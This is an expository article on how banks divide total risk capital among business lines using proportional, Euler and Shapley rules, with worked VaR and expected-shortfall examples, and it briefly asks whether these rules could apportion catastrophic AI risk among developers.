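# Euler and Marginal-Contribution Capital Allocation in Banks, and Whether It Could Divide a Catastrophic AI Risk Total

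## How banks measure a total risk that is smaller than the sum of its parts

Capital allocation divides a bank's total risk among the business lines that create it. A bank can measure the risk of each line, such as corporate lending, bond trading or mortgages. These risks usually add up to more than the risk of the whole bank, because the lines seldom all do badly in the same year. The bank therefore needs a rule for deciding how much of the total belongs to each line. Euler allocation bases a line's share on how fast the total rises as the line grows slightly. Shapley allocation averages what the line adds to the total over every order in which the bank could have assembled its lines. A with-and-without calculation compares the total with what it would be if the line closed.

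Catastrophic risk from AI poses a similar problem. Several companies build and release powerful models, and the public bears the combined risk, whatever each company's own figure is. Whether the banks' rules could divide that total depends on what the rules assume, starting with how a bank measures risk.

### Economic capital

Economic capital is the amount of money a bank estimates it needs to survive losses up to a chosen level of severity. The Basel Committee, through which bank supervisors from many countries set common standards, reviewed large banks' methods in *Range of practices and issues in economic capital frameworks* (2009). The review treats economic capital as a measure of risk, distinct from the capital a bank actually holds. Economic capital covers only unexpected losses. If a lender expects 1% of its loans to fail, it builds those losses into its interest rates and provisions,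 and its economic capital covers the additional losses in a year when 4% fail.

A bank decides how bad a year to prepare for largely based on the credit rating it wants. In a 2007 industry survey cited by the Basel Committee, banks equated an AA rating with a 0.02% to 0.07% chance of default. By that measure, a bank seeking an AA rating needs enough capital to survive all but the worst two to seven years in ten thousand.

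Banks first developed economic capital to compare their activities with one another, and only later used it to judge whether the whole bank was safe. They use it in pricing to set the minimum a loan must earn. Suppose a loan takes up 800,000 euros of economic capital and shareholders want a 10% return on capital at risk. The loan must then earn 80,000 euros a year on top of funding costs and expected losses, or the bank should turn it down. Banks can compare whole business lines in the same way. If two lines each earn 12 million euros, but one needs 100 million of economic capital and the other 60 million, the first returns 12% on its capital and the second 20%. Many banks also give each line a capital allowance in the annual budget and expect its managers to keep their risk within it. Tying managers' pay to economic capital was much rarer in 2009, although it was reportedly pay that got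 managers interested in how head office calculated the figure.

All of these uses need a figure for the part as well as for the whole. *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* (Tasche, 2007) adds another use, the search for concentrations, or exposures large enough to threaten the bank. The practice continues. Deutsche Bank's *Pillar 3 Report Q42025*, a regulatory disclosure, covers separate economic capital models for credit, market, operational and strategic risk, and the diversification between them.

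### Value-at-Risk and expected shortfall

To turn a range of possible losses into one amount of money, a bank needs a risk measure. The two most common are Value-at-Risk (VaR), the loss that the bank exceeds only with a stated small probability over a stated period, and expected shortfall (ES), the average loss in the worst stated fraction of cases. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2015), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, give the standard definitions. For a loss $L$ and a confidence level $\alpha$, such as 95%,

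$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L) = \inf\{\ell : P(L \le \ell) \ge \alpha\}$$

which is the smallest amount $\ell$ such that the loss stays at or below it with probability at least $\alpha$. Expected shortfall averages VaR over all the levels from $\alpha$ upwards:

$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha(L) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 \mathrm{VaR}_u(L)\,du$$

A hypothetical portfolio has 100 equally likely outcomes for the coming year. In the five worst it loses 80, 30, 15, 12 and 10 million, and in the sixth worst it loses 8 million. The 95% VaR is 8 million, since 95 of the 100 outcomes are no worse than that. The 95% ES is the average of the five worst losses, 147 divided by 5, or 29.4 million. If the worst loss were 800 million instead of 80 million, VaR would still be 8 million, but ES would rise to 173.4 million. Emmer and colleagues count this insensitivity to the size of extreme losses among the main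 criticisms of VaR.

Regulators have partly moved from VaR to ES. Under the Basel rules for trading losses, banks that use their own models are to replace 99% VaR with 97.5% ES (*Probability equivalent level of Value at Risk and higher-order Expected Shortfalls*, 2022). The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the chapter that contains the ES requirement, keeps a 99.9% one-year VaR for the risk that a borrower or bond issuer defaults. European insurance rules also still use VaR, although Laudagé and Sass (2025) write in *PELVE from a regulatory perspective* that there is broad agreement that ES is the better measure.

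### Diversification, and a case where it seems to fail

Diversification is the reduction in risk that comes from holding positions that do not move in perfect step. Correlation measures how closely two losses move together, from −1 (one rises exactly as the other falls) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (perfect step). Diversification works even when losses do not offset each other. Two unrelated activities are steadier together than either is alone, relative to their size, because a bad year in one will often coincide with an ordinary year in the other.

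A risk measure $\rho$ that always respects this is sub-additive: the combined portfolio is never riskier than the sum of its parts,

$$\rho(L_1 + L_2) \le \rho(L_1) + \rho(L_2).$$

Sub-additivity is one of four properties that *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed for any sound risk measure. Another is homogeneity of degree 1, which means that doubling every position doubles the risk. The other two are that a position that never loses more than another cannot count as riskier, and that adding a guaranteed gain lowers the risk by exactly the amount of the gain. ES has all four properties, but VaR can violate sub-additivity, even in a portfolio of two loans.

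Two independent loans each lose 100 with probability 4% and otherwise lose nothing. Each loan alone has a 95% VaR of zero, because it loses nothing 96% of the time. The probability that neither fails is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16%, which is below 95%, and the probability that at most one fails is 99.84%. The 95% VaR of the pair is therefore 100, while the individual VaRs sum to zero. By this measure, the bank has more risk when it spreads its money over two borrowers than when it lends it all to one.

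ES gives a more sensible answer. The worst 5% of cases for a single loan are the 4% in which it loses 100 and another 1% in which it loses nothing, so the average loss is 80. For the pair, the worst 5% are the 0.16% of cases in which it loses 200 and another 4.84% in which it loses 100, so the average loss is 103.2, well below the stand-alone total of 160.

How much this matters in practice depends on the kind of loss. VaR is sub-additive when losses follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) or a closely related one. The Basel Committee reported that many practitioners rarely met the problem and thought it mainly academic, but the Committee also expected more trouble with credit and operational risk than with market risk. The practitioners' view is easier to accept for a book of traded shares than for anything that resembles the two loans, where a large loss is unlikely and most years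 show no loss at all. By 2009, some banks had already compromised by using VaR to measure the total, because senior managers found it easier to relate to a target rating, and ES to divide it.

A total risk can also exceed the sum of its parts for reasons unrelated to the choice of risk measure. For example, a bank may lend in a foreign currency to people who earn their wages in the local one. If the local currency falls, the loans become harder to repay and more borrowers default. If one team measures currency risk with defaults held fixed, and another measures default risk with the exchange rate held fixed, neither counts the defaults caused by the currency's fall. Adding their two figures can then understate the total risk, even though bankers usually regard addition as the cautious method.

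### Three business lines

A small bank with three business lines, A, B and C, is used here to compare the allocation rules. Each line's yearly losses follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero, so gains and losses are equally likely and there is no expected loss to subtract. The standard deviation, which measures how widely results scatter around the mean, is 100 million euros for A, 60 million for B and 80 million for C. A and B have a correlation of 0.5, so they tend to do badly at the same time. A and C are uncorrelated. B and C have a correlation of −0.25, so C tends to do somewhat better when B does worse.

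The variance of the total, which is the square of its standard deviation, equals the sum of the three separate variances plus twice the covariance of each pair. A covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. For the bank this gives

$$100^2 + 60^2 + 80^2 + 2\,(0.5 \times 100 \times 60 + 0 - 0.25 \times 60 \times 80)$$

$$= 20{,}000 + 2\,(3{,}000 - 1{,}200) = 23{,}600.$$

The square root is 153.6 million, which is 36% below the 240 million sum of the three stand-alone standard deviations. Tasche calls the ratio of the two figures, here 0.64, the diversification index. The total would have been 141.4 million if every correlation were zero and 240 million if every correlation were 1.

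The saving is uneven across the pairs:

| Lines combined | Sum of stand-alone standard deviations (millions) | Standard deviation of the combination (millions) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 160 | 140.0 | 12.5% |
| A and C | 180 | 128.1 | 28.9% |
| B and C | 140 | 87.2 | 37.7% |
| A, B and C | 240 | 153.6 | 36.0% |

For normal losses the step from standard deviation to ES is a single multiplication. The VaR at level $u$ is $\sigma z_u$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $z_u$ is the point that a standard bell curve stays below with probability $u$. Averaging over all levels above $\alpha$ gives

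$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha = \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(z_\alpha)}{1-\alpha}$$

with $\varphi$ for the height of the curve. At 97.5%, $z_\alpha$ is 1.96, the height there is 0.0584, and dividing by 0.025 gives about 2.34. The bank's ES is therefore 359.1 million, and the stand-alone figures are 233.8, 140.3 and 187.0 million, which sum to 561.1 million. Because the factor is the same everywhere, any percentage split of the standard deviation is also a split of the ES. The 99% VaR, incidentally, would be 2.33 standard deviations, or 357.4 million, so the change in the Basel rules would hardly affect a bank whose losses were really normal.

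Real banks report smaller savings, at least across broad types of risk. In the 2007 survey, most estimates lay between 10% and 30%. More than 60% of banks combined their risks with a table of correlations, as above, and fewer than 20% simulated the underlying causes of loss. Banks often had too little data to estimate the correlations, so staff filled in the table by judgement, sometimes rounding to the nearest quarter. Many supervisors did not accept the resulting savings. The Basel Committee's trading rules now reflect some of that doubt. They take the average of two figures, one from a model that recognises diversification across classes of risk and the other the plain sum of the classes. If A, B and C were such classes, the bank's figure would be 460.1 million, midway between 359.1 and 561.1.

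### Scaling everyone down by the same percentage

The obvious way to divide 153.6 million is to shrink every stand-alone figure until the sum fits. Each line's share is its own risk multiplied by the ratio of the total to the stand-alone sum:

$$K_i = \rho(X_i)\,\frac{\rho(X)}{\sum_j \rho(X_j)}$$

where $X_i$ is line $i$'s result, $X$ is the whole bank's and $K_i$ is the share. A receives 64.0 million, B 38.4 million and C 51.2 million. The shares add up exactly to the total, a property known as full allocation. Scaringi and Bianchetti (2025), in *Sharpening Shapley Allocation*, a study by two risk specialists from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, observe that banks often use this proportional rule because it is simple to apply, although it takes no account of how the lines depend on one another.

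Proportional allocation gives every line the same 36% discount, including A, whose losses tend to coincide with B's, and C, which does most to steady the bank. Suppose a second bank has the same three standard deviations but correlations of −0.2 between A and B, 0.375 between A and C, and 0 between B and C. The covariances are still 3,000 and −1,200 but belong to different pairs, so the total is still 153.6 million. C now tends to lose money when A does, and B tends to offset A's losses. The proportional shares are still 64.0, 38.4 and 51.2. C carries 119.7 million of capital in both banks, measured in ES. If shareholders want a 10% return on that capital, C's managers must earn the same 12 million a year in both banks, even though C steadies the first and makes the second's bad years worse.

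The rule can also charge a line more capital because of a change that involves only other lines. If the correlation between A and B in the original bank rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and nothing else changes, the total rises to 168.5 million and C's share rises from 51.2 to 56.2 million, even though C's own losses and their correlations with those of A and B are the same as before. A fairer rule has to account for how much each line contributes to the total.

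Dividing a catastrophic AI risk among developers, or among their models, would also require a figure for each source alone, a figure for all of them together, and some account of the dependence between them. That dependence could be strong, because developers who rely on similar training methods may build the same flaw into several models, and a single event could then trigger harm through all of them. The risks could also partly offset each other, if one company's defences limit the damage that a rival's model can do. The losses look more like those on the two loans, with their small chance of something very bad, than like the three bell curves. The question is whether any rule can divide such a total into shares that reflect what each developer adds to it.

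## The case for Euler allocation: charging each unit the rate at which it adds to total risk

Euler allocation measures a business line's contribution to a bank's risk by how much the bank's risk rises when the line grows slightly. Suppose line A of the example bank grows by 1%, so that its standard deviation rises from 100 to 101 million euros, while B and C stay the same size. The bank's standard deviation rises by about 0.85 million, from 153.62 to 154.47 million. At that rate, the whole of A accounts for about 85 million of the total. The same calculation gives about 35 million for B and 34 million for C. The three figures add up to the bank's total because of a theorem named after the 18th-century mathematician Leonhard Euler.

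### Euler's theorem

Let $L_i$ be the loss of line $i$ and $u_i$ its size relative to today, so that $u_i = 1$ is the present size and $u_i = 1.01$ is 1% larger. The bank's loss is then $L(u) = \sum_i u_i L_i$, and its total risk is $f(u) = \rho(L(u))$. If the risk measure $\rho$ is homogeneous of degree 1, multiplying every line by the same positive number $t$ multiplies the risk by $t$:

$$f(tu) = t\,f(u).$$

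Euler's theorem states that if $f$ also has continuous derivatives,

$$f(u) = \sum_i u_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial u_i}(u).$$

To prove the theorem, we differentiate both sides of $f(tu) = t f(u)$ with respect to $t$. The left side becomes $\sum_i u_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial u_i}(tu)$ by the chain rule, and the right side becomes $f(u)$. Setting $t = 1$ gives the theorem. At the bank's present size every $u_i$ is 1, so the total risk is the sum of the derivatives. Each derivative is the Euler contribution of one line.

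The converse also holds. If the equation is true at every $u$, then the derivative of $f(tu)/t$ with respect to $t$ is

$$\frac{\sum_i t u_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial u_i}(tu) - f(tu)}{t^2} = 0,$$

so $f(tu)/t$ never changes, and $f$ must be homogeneous of degree 1. Contributions of this kind therefore add up to the total for such measures and for no others. Variance, for example, quadruples when a bank doubles in size. The derivatives of the example bank's variance are 26,000, 10,800 and 10,400, which sum to 47,200, twice the actual variance of 23,600. Halving them would solve the problem, because variance is homogeneous of degree 2. No such correction works for a measure without a fixed degree, such as a probability, which cannot exceed 1 however large the sources of risk become.

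### Contributions to standard deviation, VaR and ES

The variance of $L(u)$ is the sum of $u_j u_k \mathrm{Cov}(L_j, L_k)$ over all pairs of lines, counting each line with itself. Its derivative with respect to $u_i$ is twice the covariance between line $i$ and the whole bank. The derivative of a square root is the derivative of the quantity inside it, divided by twice the root, so the contribution to the standard deviation is

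$$K_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(L_i, L)}{\sigma(L)}.$$

A line's covariance with the bank is its own variance plus its covariances with the other lines. For A this is 10,000 + 3,000 + 0, or 13,000. For B it is 3,600 + 3,000 − 1,200, or 5,400, and for C it is 6,400 + 0 − 1,200, or 5,200. Dividing each by 153.6 gives the Euler shares:

| Line | Stand-alone risk (millions) | Proportional share | Euler share | Euler share as % of stand-alone risk |
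|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 64.0 | 84.6 | 85% |
| B | 60 | 38.4 | 35.2 | 59% |
| C | 80 | 51.2 | 33.8 | 42% |
| Bank | 240 | 153.6 | 153.6 | 64% |

A now gets only a 15% discount, and C, which does the most to stabilize the bank's overall results, gets 58%. C carries less capital than B, even though C's own results vary more.

Euler allocation also avoids both of the proportional rule's faults. C's share is 33.8 million in the original bank but 61.2 million in the second bank, where its losses tend to coincide with A's. If the correlation between A and B in the original bank rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the shares of A and B rise to 91.4 and 46.3 million, and C's falls to 30.9 million.

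Bank losses seldom follow a normal distribution, so banks also need formulas for VaR and ES that work more generally. Tasche gives both, for losses that vary smoothly enough. A line's contribution to VaR is its expected loss when the whole bank's loss is exactly equal to VaR. Its contribution to ES is its expected loss across all the cases in the tail:

$$K_i^{\mathrm{VaR}} = E[L_i \mid L = \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L)], \qquad K_i^{\mathrm{ES}} = E[L_i \mid L \ge \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L)].$$

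Enlarging a line also changes which cases are among the worst, but the ES formula doesn't need a term for this. When the enlargement is small, the cases that enter the tail have nearly the same total loss as those that leave it, so exchanging them hardly affects the average.

The earlier portfolio with 100 equally likely outcomes shows how the two formulas work. Suppose the portfolio belongs to a bond desk and a share desk, whose losses in the six worst outcomes are as follows, in millions:

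| Outcome | Bond desk | Share desk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Second worst | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Third worst | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Fourth worst | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Fifth worst | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Sixth worst | 11 | −3 | 8 |

The 95% ES is 29.4 million, the average of the five worst totals. Each desk's contribution is its average loss in those five outcomes, which is 18.0 million for the bond desk and 11.4 million for the share desk. The 95% VaR is 8 million, the total loss in the sixth-worst outcome, and each desk's contribution is its loss in that outcome alone. The bond desk contributes 11 million and the share desk minus 3 million, because the share desk made money in that outcome. A bank can estimate ES contributions by averaging simulated losses over the tail. For VaR, Tasche recommends smoothing over outcomes close to the VaR, since a single outcome is a poor guide.

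With normally distributed losses, A's share of the total is 55.1%, B's is 22.9% and C's is 22.0% under all three measures. For 97.5% ES, these shares are 197.8, 82.2 and 79.1 million of the bank's 359.1 million.

### Which line should grow

The strongest argument for Euler allocation concerns a bank's decisions about where to expand. Banks compare their business lines by return on risk-adjusted capital (RORAC), which is expected profit divided by risk capital. A line's RORAC therefore depends on how the bank has divided its total risk capital among the lines.

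Suppose A expects to earn 17.0 million euros next year, B 8.4 million and C 10.5 million. The bank's return is 35.9 million on 359.1 million of capital, or 10.0%. The two allocation rules give very different returns for the lines:

| Line | Expected profit (millions) | RORAC with proportional shares | RORAC with Euler shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.0 | 11.4% | 8.6% |
| B | 8.4 | 9.4% | 10.2% |
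| C | 10.5 | 8.8% | 13.3% |

Managers who used the proportional shares would expand A. If A and its profit both grew by 10%, the bank's return would fall from 10.0% to 9.9%. Expanding C by 10% instead would raise the bank's return to 10.06%, even though C has the lowest return of the three under the proportional rule.

Tasche calls a set of contributions RORAC compatible if they never mislead the bank in this way: whenever a line's return is above the bank's, expanding the line by a small enough amount must raise the bank's return. He proved that, for a smooth risk measure, only the derivatives have this property for every possible set of expected profits. The reasoning is short. Let $M$ be the bank's expected profit, $m_i$ the line's expected profit and $K_i$ the derivative of total risk. As line $i$ grows, the bank's return changes at the rate

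$$\frac{m_i\,\rho(L) - M K_i}{\rho(L)^2}.$$

If $K_i$ is positive, this rate is positive exactly when the line's return on its Euler capital, $m_i/K_i$, exceeds the bank's return, $M/\rho(L)$. If the bank replaced $K_i$ with any other figure, then at some level of profit the line's return would look higher than the bank's when it was actually lower, or the reverse.

The same comparison helps a bank find concentrations. Tasche divides each line's Euler share by its stand-alone risk and compares the result with the bank's diversification index, which is 0.64 here. B (0.59) and C (0.42) are below the index, so expanding either slightly would make the bank better diversified. The risk is concentrated in A, which is above the index at 0.85.

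### Fairness between the lines

Other writers derived the same rule from conditions that a fair division should meet. Kalkbrener's *An axiomatic approach to capital allocation* (2005) requires that no unit's share exceed its stand-alone risk, so that no unit is penalised for belonging to a diversified bank. According to Tasche's summary of the result, Euler allocation is the only rule that meets this condition and some more technical ones when the risk measure is sub-additive and homogeneous of degree 1.

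Euler allocation meets the condition when the risk measure is sub-additive. Adding a small slice of a line then raises the bank's risk by no more than the slice's own risk, so the rate of increase cannot exceed the line's stand-alone risk. VaR does not guarantee this, because it is not always sub-additive. According to Tasche, the problem appears in loan portfolios more often as a contribution larger than the loan's stand-alone risk than as a total larger than the sum of the stand-alone risks.

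Denault (2001), in *Coherent allocation of risk capital*, treated the units as players in a cooperative game, in which a group can leave if the others charge it too much. His "no undercut" condition requires that no group of units carry more capital than it would need by itself. The Euler shares meet this condition for each pair of A, B and C. A and B together carry 119.8 million, against the 140.0 million they would need as a separate bank. A and C carry 118.5 million instead of 128.1 million, and B and C carry 69.0 million instead of 87.2 million. Denault also required that a holding of cash reduce the capital by exactly its own amount, and that two units receive equal shares if they add the same risk to every group of other units, a condition called symmetry. To derive the Euler rule, he assumed that the players are divisible, so that a fraction of a unit can join a group.

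In *Coherent risk measures, coherent capital allocations, and the gradient allocation principle*, Buch and Dorfleitner found that when Euler allocation is applied to whole units, full allocation corresponds to homogeneity of the risk measure and "no undercut" corresponds to sub-additivity. But symmetry holds across all portfolios only if the risk measure is linear, which means it gives no credit for diversification.

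A simple version of their counterexample has two units. One is a hedge against an investment. It makes 50 million euros in the bad cases where the investment loses 100 million, and loses 50 million in the equally likely cases where the investment gains 100 million. The other unit holds one and a half times the same investment, plus 100 million in cash. If the investment has an ES of 100 million and its gains and losses are symmetrical, each unit has a stand-alone ES of 50 million. Symmetry would require equal shares, but Euler allocation gives the hedge minus 50 million and the other unit plus 50 million. A bank would probably prefer the Euler figures, since expanding the hedge would make it safer and expanding the other unit would not. The problem does not arise in the example bank. Buch and Dorfleitner show that symmetry holds when standard deviation is the risk measure and every loss has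 a mean of zero.

In *Optimal Capital Allocation Principles*, Dhaene, Tsanakas and colleagues (2012) choose shares that keep each unit's capital as close as possible to its actual losses, with more weight on the scenarios that management cares about most. If only the tail scenarios count and closeness is measured by squared difference, the best share is the unit's average loss in the tail, which is its Euler contribution to ES. Other weights lead to other rules, so this argument supports Euler allocation as a reasonable choice but not the only one.

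### What the result assumes

Tasche's argument depends on three assumptions about the units:

- The bank's total loss is the sum of the units' losses.
- The bank can make each unit larger or smaller by any proportion, and the unit's loss changes in the same proportion.
- The joint probability distribution of the units' losses, per unit of exposure, stays fixed while the exposures change.

Holdings of widely traded shares come close to meeting all three. An investor who owns 1% more of a large company's shares loses 1% more when the price falls, and the extra purchase barely affects the price. Mortgages fit less well. A lender that doubles its business in one city may have to accept weaker borrowers and may push up house prices, so the new loans will not behave like the old ones. Buch, Dorfleitner and Wimmer (2011), in *Risk capital allocation for RORAC optimization*, consider proportional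 scaling realistic for a large, well-diversified loan book, but not for one that has shrunk almost to nothing. They consider Euler allocation suitable for businesses made up of many small contracts, but prefer to compare the firm's risk with and without each contract when there are only a few large ones.

AI developers would be hard to scale in this sense. A 1% larger developer might have 1% more users, 1% more computing power, or a slightly more capable model, and each would affect the chance of a catastrophe differently. Developers also react to one another, so expanding one could change the risk from the rest.

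The assumption that losses add up fails when two causes must combine to produce a loss, as with the foreign-currency loans described earlier. Martin and Tasche (2007) proposed a way to apply Euler allocation to such causes. They take the bank's expected loss given the state of one cause, such as the exchange rate, and calculate the Euler contribution of that expected loss to the total. With standard deviation as the measure, the result is the share of the variance in losses that the cause explains, but these shares need not add up to 100%. In Tasche's illustration, two correlated economic factors drive two loan portfolios. If the bank holds only the first portfolio, the first factor explains all of its risk, but the second factor still has a positive share because of the correlation. For several AI systems exposed to a common cause, the method could rank the causes by importance but would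 not divide the total among them.

Euler's theorem also requires the total risk to change smoothly as units grow or shrink. The two independent loans from the previous section, each of 100 with a 4% chance of failing, do not meet this condition. Their combined 95% ES is 103.2. Increasing one loan to 101 raises the ES by 0.8, but reducing it to 99 lowers the ES by only 0.232, so there is no single rate to use as that loan's contribution.

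When the loans are 100 and 101, each has a definite rate, but the 1% difference in size makes the larger loan's contribution more than three times the smaller's, at 80.8 against 23.2. Any failure of the larger loan is among the worst outcomes, and such failures fill four of the five percentage points in the tail, leaving only one for cases in which the smaller loan fails alone. Banks with thousands of loans rarely see such jumps in contribution, because no single loan matters much. Such jumps are more likely when the total consists of a few rare and very large losses.

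### Share of capital and share of losses

A line's share of ES can differ from its expected share of the loss in a bad year, though the two are easy to confuse. *A tale of two allocations* (Mohammed and Furman, 2026) compares them. The bond desk in the table above accounts for 90 of the 147 million lost across the five worst outcomes, so its share of ES is 61.2%. It caused 87.5%, 16.7%, 66.7%, 16.7% and 30.0% of the loss in the individual outcomes, an average of only 43.5%. The share desk caused most of the loss in three of the five.

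The gap arises because the ES share gives more weight to larger losses, while the expected share counts every tail outcome equally. If $R_i = L_i/L$ is the line's share of the loss in a given outcome, Mohammed and Furman show that the line's share of ES exceeds its expected share by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(L, R_i \mid \text{tail})}{E[L \mid \text{tail}]}.$$

The difference is positive when the line tends to cause a larger part of larger losses, as the bond desk does. The two shares agree at every level of the tail only if the line's expected part of the loss is the same however large the loss is. This is true of A, B and C because their losses are normal with a mean of zero. A's expected part, for example, is 55.1% of any total loss. Mohammed and Furman work out the case of independent normal lines, and the same calculation applies to correlated ones. They also show that when losses cannot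 be negative, the difference is at most half the standard deviation of the total loss within the tail, divided by its mean there.

As the confidence level approaches 100%, the gap between the two shares depends on the ratio of ES to VaR. For normal losses with a mean of zero, the ratio falls towards 1, from 1.19 at the 97.5% level to 1.09 at 99.9%. Whenever the ratio approaches 1 and losses cannot be negative, the gap shrinks to zero, even if neither share approaches a fixed value.

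Heavy-tailed losses behave differently. Under a Pareto distribution, the chance of a loss greater than $x$ is proportional to $x^{-a}$, so a lower $a$ makes enormous losses more likely. The ratio of ES to VaR is $a/(a-1)$ at every confidence level, which is 3 when $a$ is 1.5. As long as this ratio stays bounded, if either of the two shares approaches a limit, the other must approach the same limit. For example, suppose two lines have equal scale and losses that always rise and fall together, but one has $a = 1.5$ and the other $a = 3$. At the 99% level, the heavier-tailed line has 90% of the ES and, on average, 86% of the loss. At 99.99% the figures are 98% and 97%, and both continue towards 100%.

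The shares can separate permanently if the ratio grows without limit. Mohammed and Furman construct a case in which the share of ES settles at one value while the expected share keeps rising and falling. They also note that the ratio stays bounded in every standard model of extreme losses, so this case matters mostly for unusual distributions. The gap at ordinary confidence levels seems more important in practice. A bank that wants enough money to cover its losses has good reason to give the 80 million outcome more weight than the 10 million one. A regulator that wants to know which desk is usually responsible for a bad year would do better with the expected share.

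### When managers act separately

Schwaiger (2006), in a working paper from the Vienna University of Technology, objected that Euler allocation is incompatible with the decentralised way in which large financial institutions manage risk. To see one reason for concern, suppose C's managers in the example bank halve their business. B's own losses don't change, but B loses half of its natural hedge, and its Euler capital rises from 82.2 to 99.2 million euros of ES. B's expected profit is still 8.4 million euros, so its return falls from 10.2% to 8.5%. If the bank requires 10%, B's managers miss their target because of a decision made in another department.

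The higher charge describes the risk correctly, because B now adds more to the bank's total than it did before. Head office would want to know this before approving C's plans. But the charge is a poor basis for judging B's managers. Buch and colleagues acknowledge that such spillovers can make the method hard for managers to accept, and they recommend separating the divisions' risks to some extent in practice. A bank could do this by fixing each line's charge for a year at a time, though the figures would then be partly out of date.

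Buch and colleagues also show that managers who follow the Euler figures can reduce the bank's return. Tasche's result covers only small expansions, and it does not specify how small. In their example, a firm has two divisions with normally distributed results and a correlation of 0.5. As each division grows, further growth adds less profit. The divisions start at sizes 1.5 and 1.7, and the firm's return is 18.451%. The return on a little extra business is 20.775% in the first division and 17.647% in the second, so the first expands to 1.85 and the second shrinks to 1.55. Both managers move in the right direction but go too far. The firm's return falls to 18.410%, while the best possible return, with both divisions at about 1.66, is 18.508%. The signals then reverse, and the divisions could go back to their starting sizes and repeat the cycle indefinitely.

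Their remedy is to add $\tfrac{1}{2}\Lambda\varepsilon^2$ to the Euler charge for an expansion of size $\varepsilon$, where $\Lambda$ is an upper limit on how sharply the risk function curves. This extra charge is negligible for a small expansion but grows quickly with size. Each manager also takes only part of the largest step that passes this stricter test. Starting from the same position, the firm reaches 18.506% after one round and 18.508% after two. Buch and colleagues prove that the procedure leads to the best return as long as the underlying profits and risks do not change over time.

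The example is a weak case against Euler allocation in a bank, since the mistake makes a difference of only four hundredths of a percentage point and a fairly simple correction removes it. But it does show that an Euler share is reliable only near the current size of the business, so a manager deciding whether to double or close a division needs a different calculation.

### Whether a company needs to allocate capital at all

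A more basic objection came from insurance. Myers and Read (2001) proposed an Euler-type allocation of an insurer's capital as a way to price its policies. Gründl and Schmeiser (2007), in *Capital Allocation for Insurance Companies—What Good Is It?*, showed that an insurer in Myers and Read's model could price its policies without dividing its capital among lines of business. They added that when the insurer must also recover the extra costs of holding capital, the proposed allocation could lead to the wrong prices. Both Tasche and Buch et al. read the 2007 article as rejecting capital allocation for insurers altogether.

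Part of this objection is hard to dispute. Dhaene and colleagues point out that allocation is notional. The money stays in one pool, so a household with a fire policy can be paid out of capital that the company's accounts assign to motor insurance. Buch and colleagues concede that a head office which knew the risks and profits of every possible plan could choose the best one without needing allocated capital or division managers.

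They reply that head offices rarely know so much. The central risk department can calculate the company's total risk because it sees every division's positions, but a division's managers know better what profit they could make on additional business because they deal with the customers. With an Euler charge, those managers can compare the risk their next contract would add with the profit they expect from it. Buch and colleagues credit Stoughton and Zechner (2007) with the first formal treatment of this idea. In that model, allocating capital to better-informed managers is consistent with maximising the value of the whole firm, but the model covers only normally distributed risks and one particular VaR rule.

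Dhaene and colleagues add that insurers, like banks, also allocate capital to compare their lines of business and to spread the cost of holding capital among their customers. These are reasons to have an allocation rule, but several rules could serve them. The specific case for Euler allocation is still Tasche's argument that it identifies which small expansions would improve the return on risk. It is therefore most useful when one office can measure the total risk, and managers elsewhere know the value of their own activities and can expand or contract them gradually.

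## The case for Shapley allocation: averaging each unit's contribution over every order of joining

An Euler share describes a bank at its present size, with every business line in place. Shapley allocation also counts what a line would add to smaller versions of the bank, including one with no other lines. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. Researchers have since used it for many other problems, including explaining the output of machine-learning models and dividing a financial system's risk among its banks.

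### Business lines as players

In cooperative game theory, players can form groups, called coalitions, and each coalition has a value or a cost. Here the players are business lines, and a coalition's cost is the risk it would have as a separate bank. In the example bank, the standard deviation is 100 million euros for A, 60 million for B and 80 million for C. It is 140.0 million for A and B together, 128.1 million for A and C, 87.2 million for B and C, and 153.6 million for all three.

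Suppose the lines join an empty bank one at a time. If A comes first, it brings 100 million of risk. B then raises the total to 140, so it adds 40, and C adds the last 13.6. Other orders give other figures:

| Order of joining | A adds (millions) | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 100.0 | 40.0 | 13.6 |
| A, C, B | 100.0 | 25.6 | 28.1 |
| B, A, C | 80.0 | 60.0 | 13.6 |
| B, C, A | 66.4 | 60.0 | 27.2 |
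| C, A, B | 48.1 | 25.6 | 80.0 |
| C, B, A | 66.4 | 7.2 | 80.0 |
| Average (Shapley share) | 76.8 | 36.4 | 40.4 |

The additions in every row sum to 153.6, apart from rounding, so the averages do too. Full allocation therefore holds for any risk measure, whether or not it is smooth or homogeneous.

For a set $N$ of $n$ lines, the general formula is

$$K_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[\rho(S \cup \{i\}) - \rho(S)\bigr]$$

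where $S$ is a group that excludes line $i$, $s$ is the number of lines in it and $\rho(S)$ is the risk of their combined losses. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. They can arrange themselves in $s!$ ways, and the lines that come after $i$ in $(n-s-1)!$ ways, out of $n!$ orders in all. Scaringi and Bianchetti point out that two terms have the largest weights, $1/n$ each: the line's stand-alone risk, and what it adds when it joins last.

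### Why B and C change places

Euler allocation gives B slightly more than C, 35.2 million against 33.8 million, but Shapley allocation gives C more than B. In a bank with three lines, the gap between two lines' Shapley shares is half the gap between their stand-alone risks plus half the gap between their risks when each is paired with the third line. C is riskier than B by 20 million alone, but B is riskier by 11.9 million when each is paired with A. C's share is therefore larger by half of 20 million minus half of 11.9 million, or 4.0 million.

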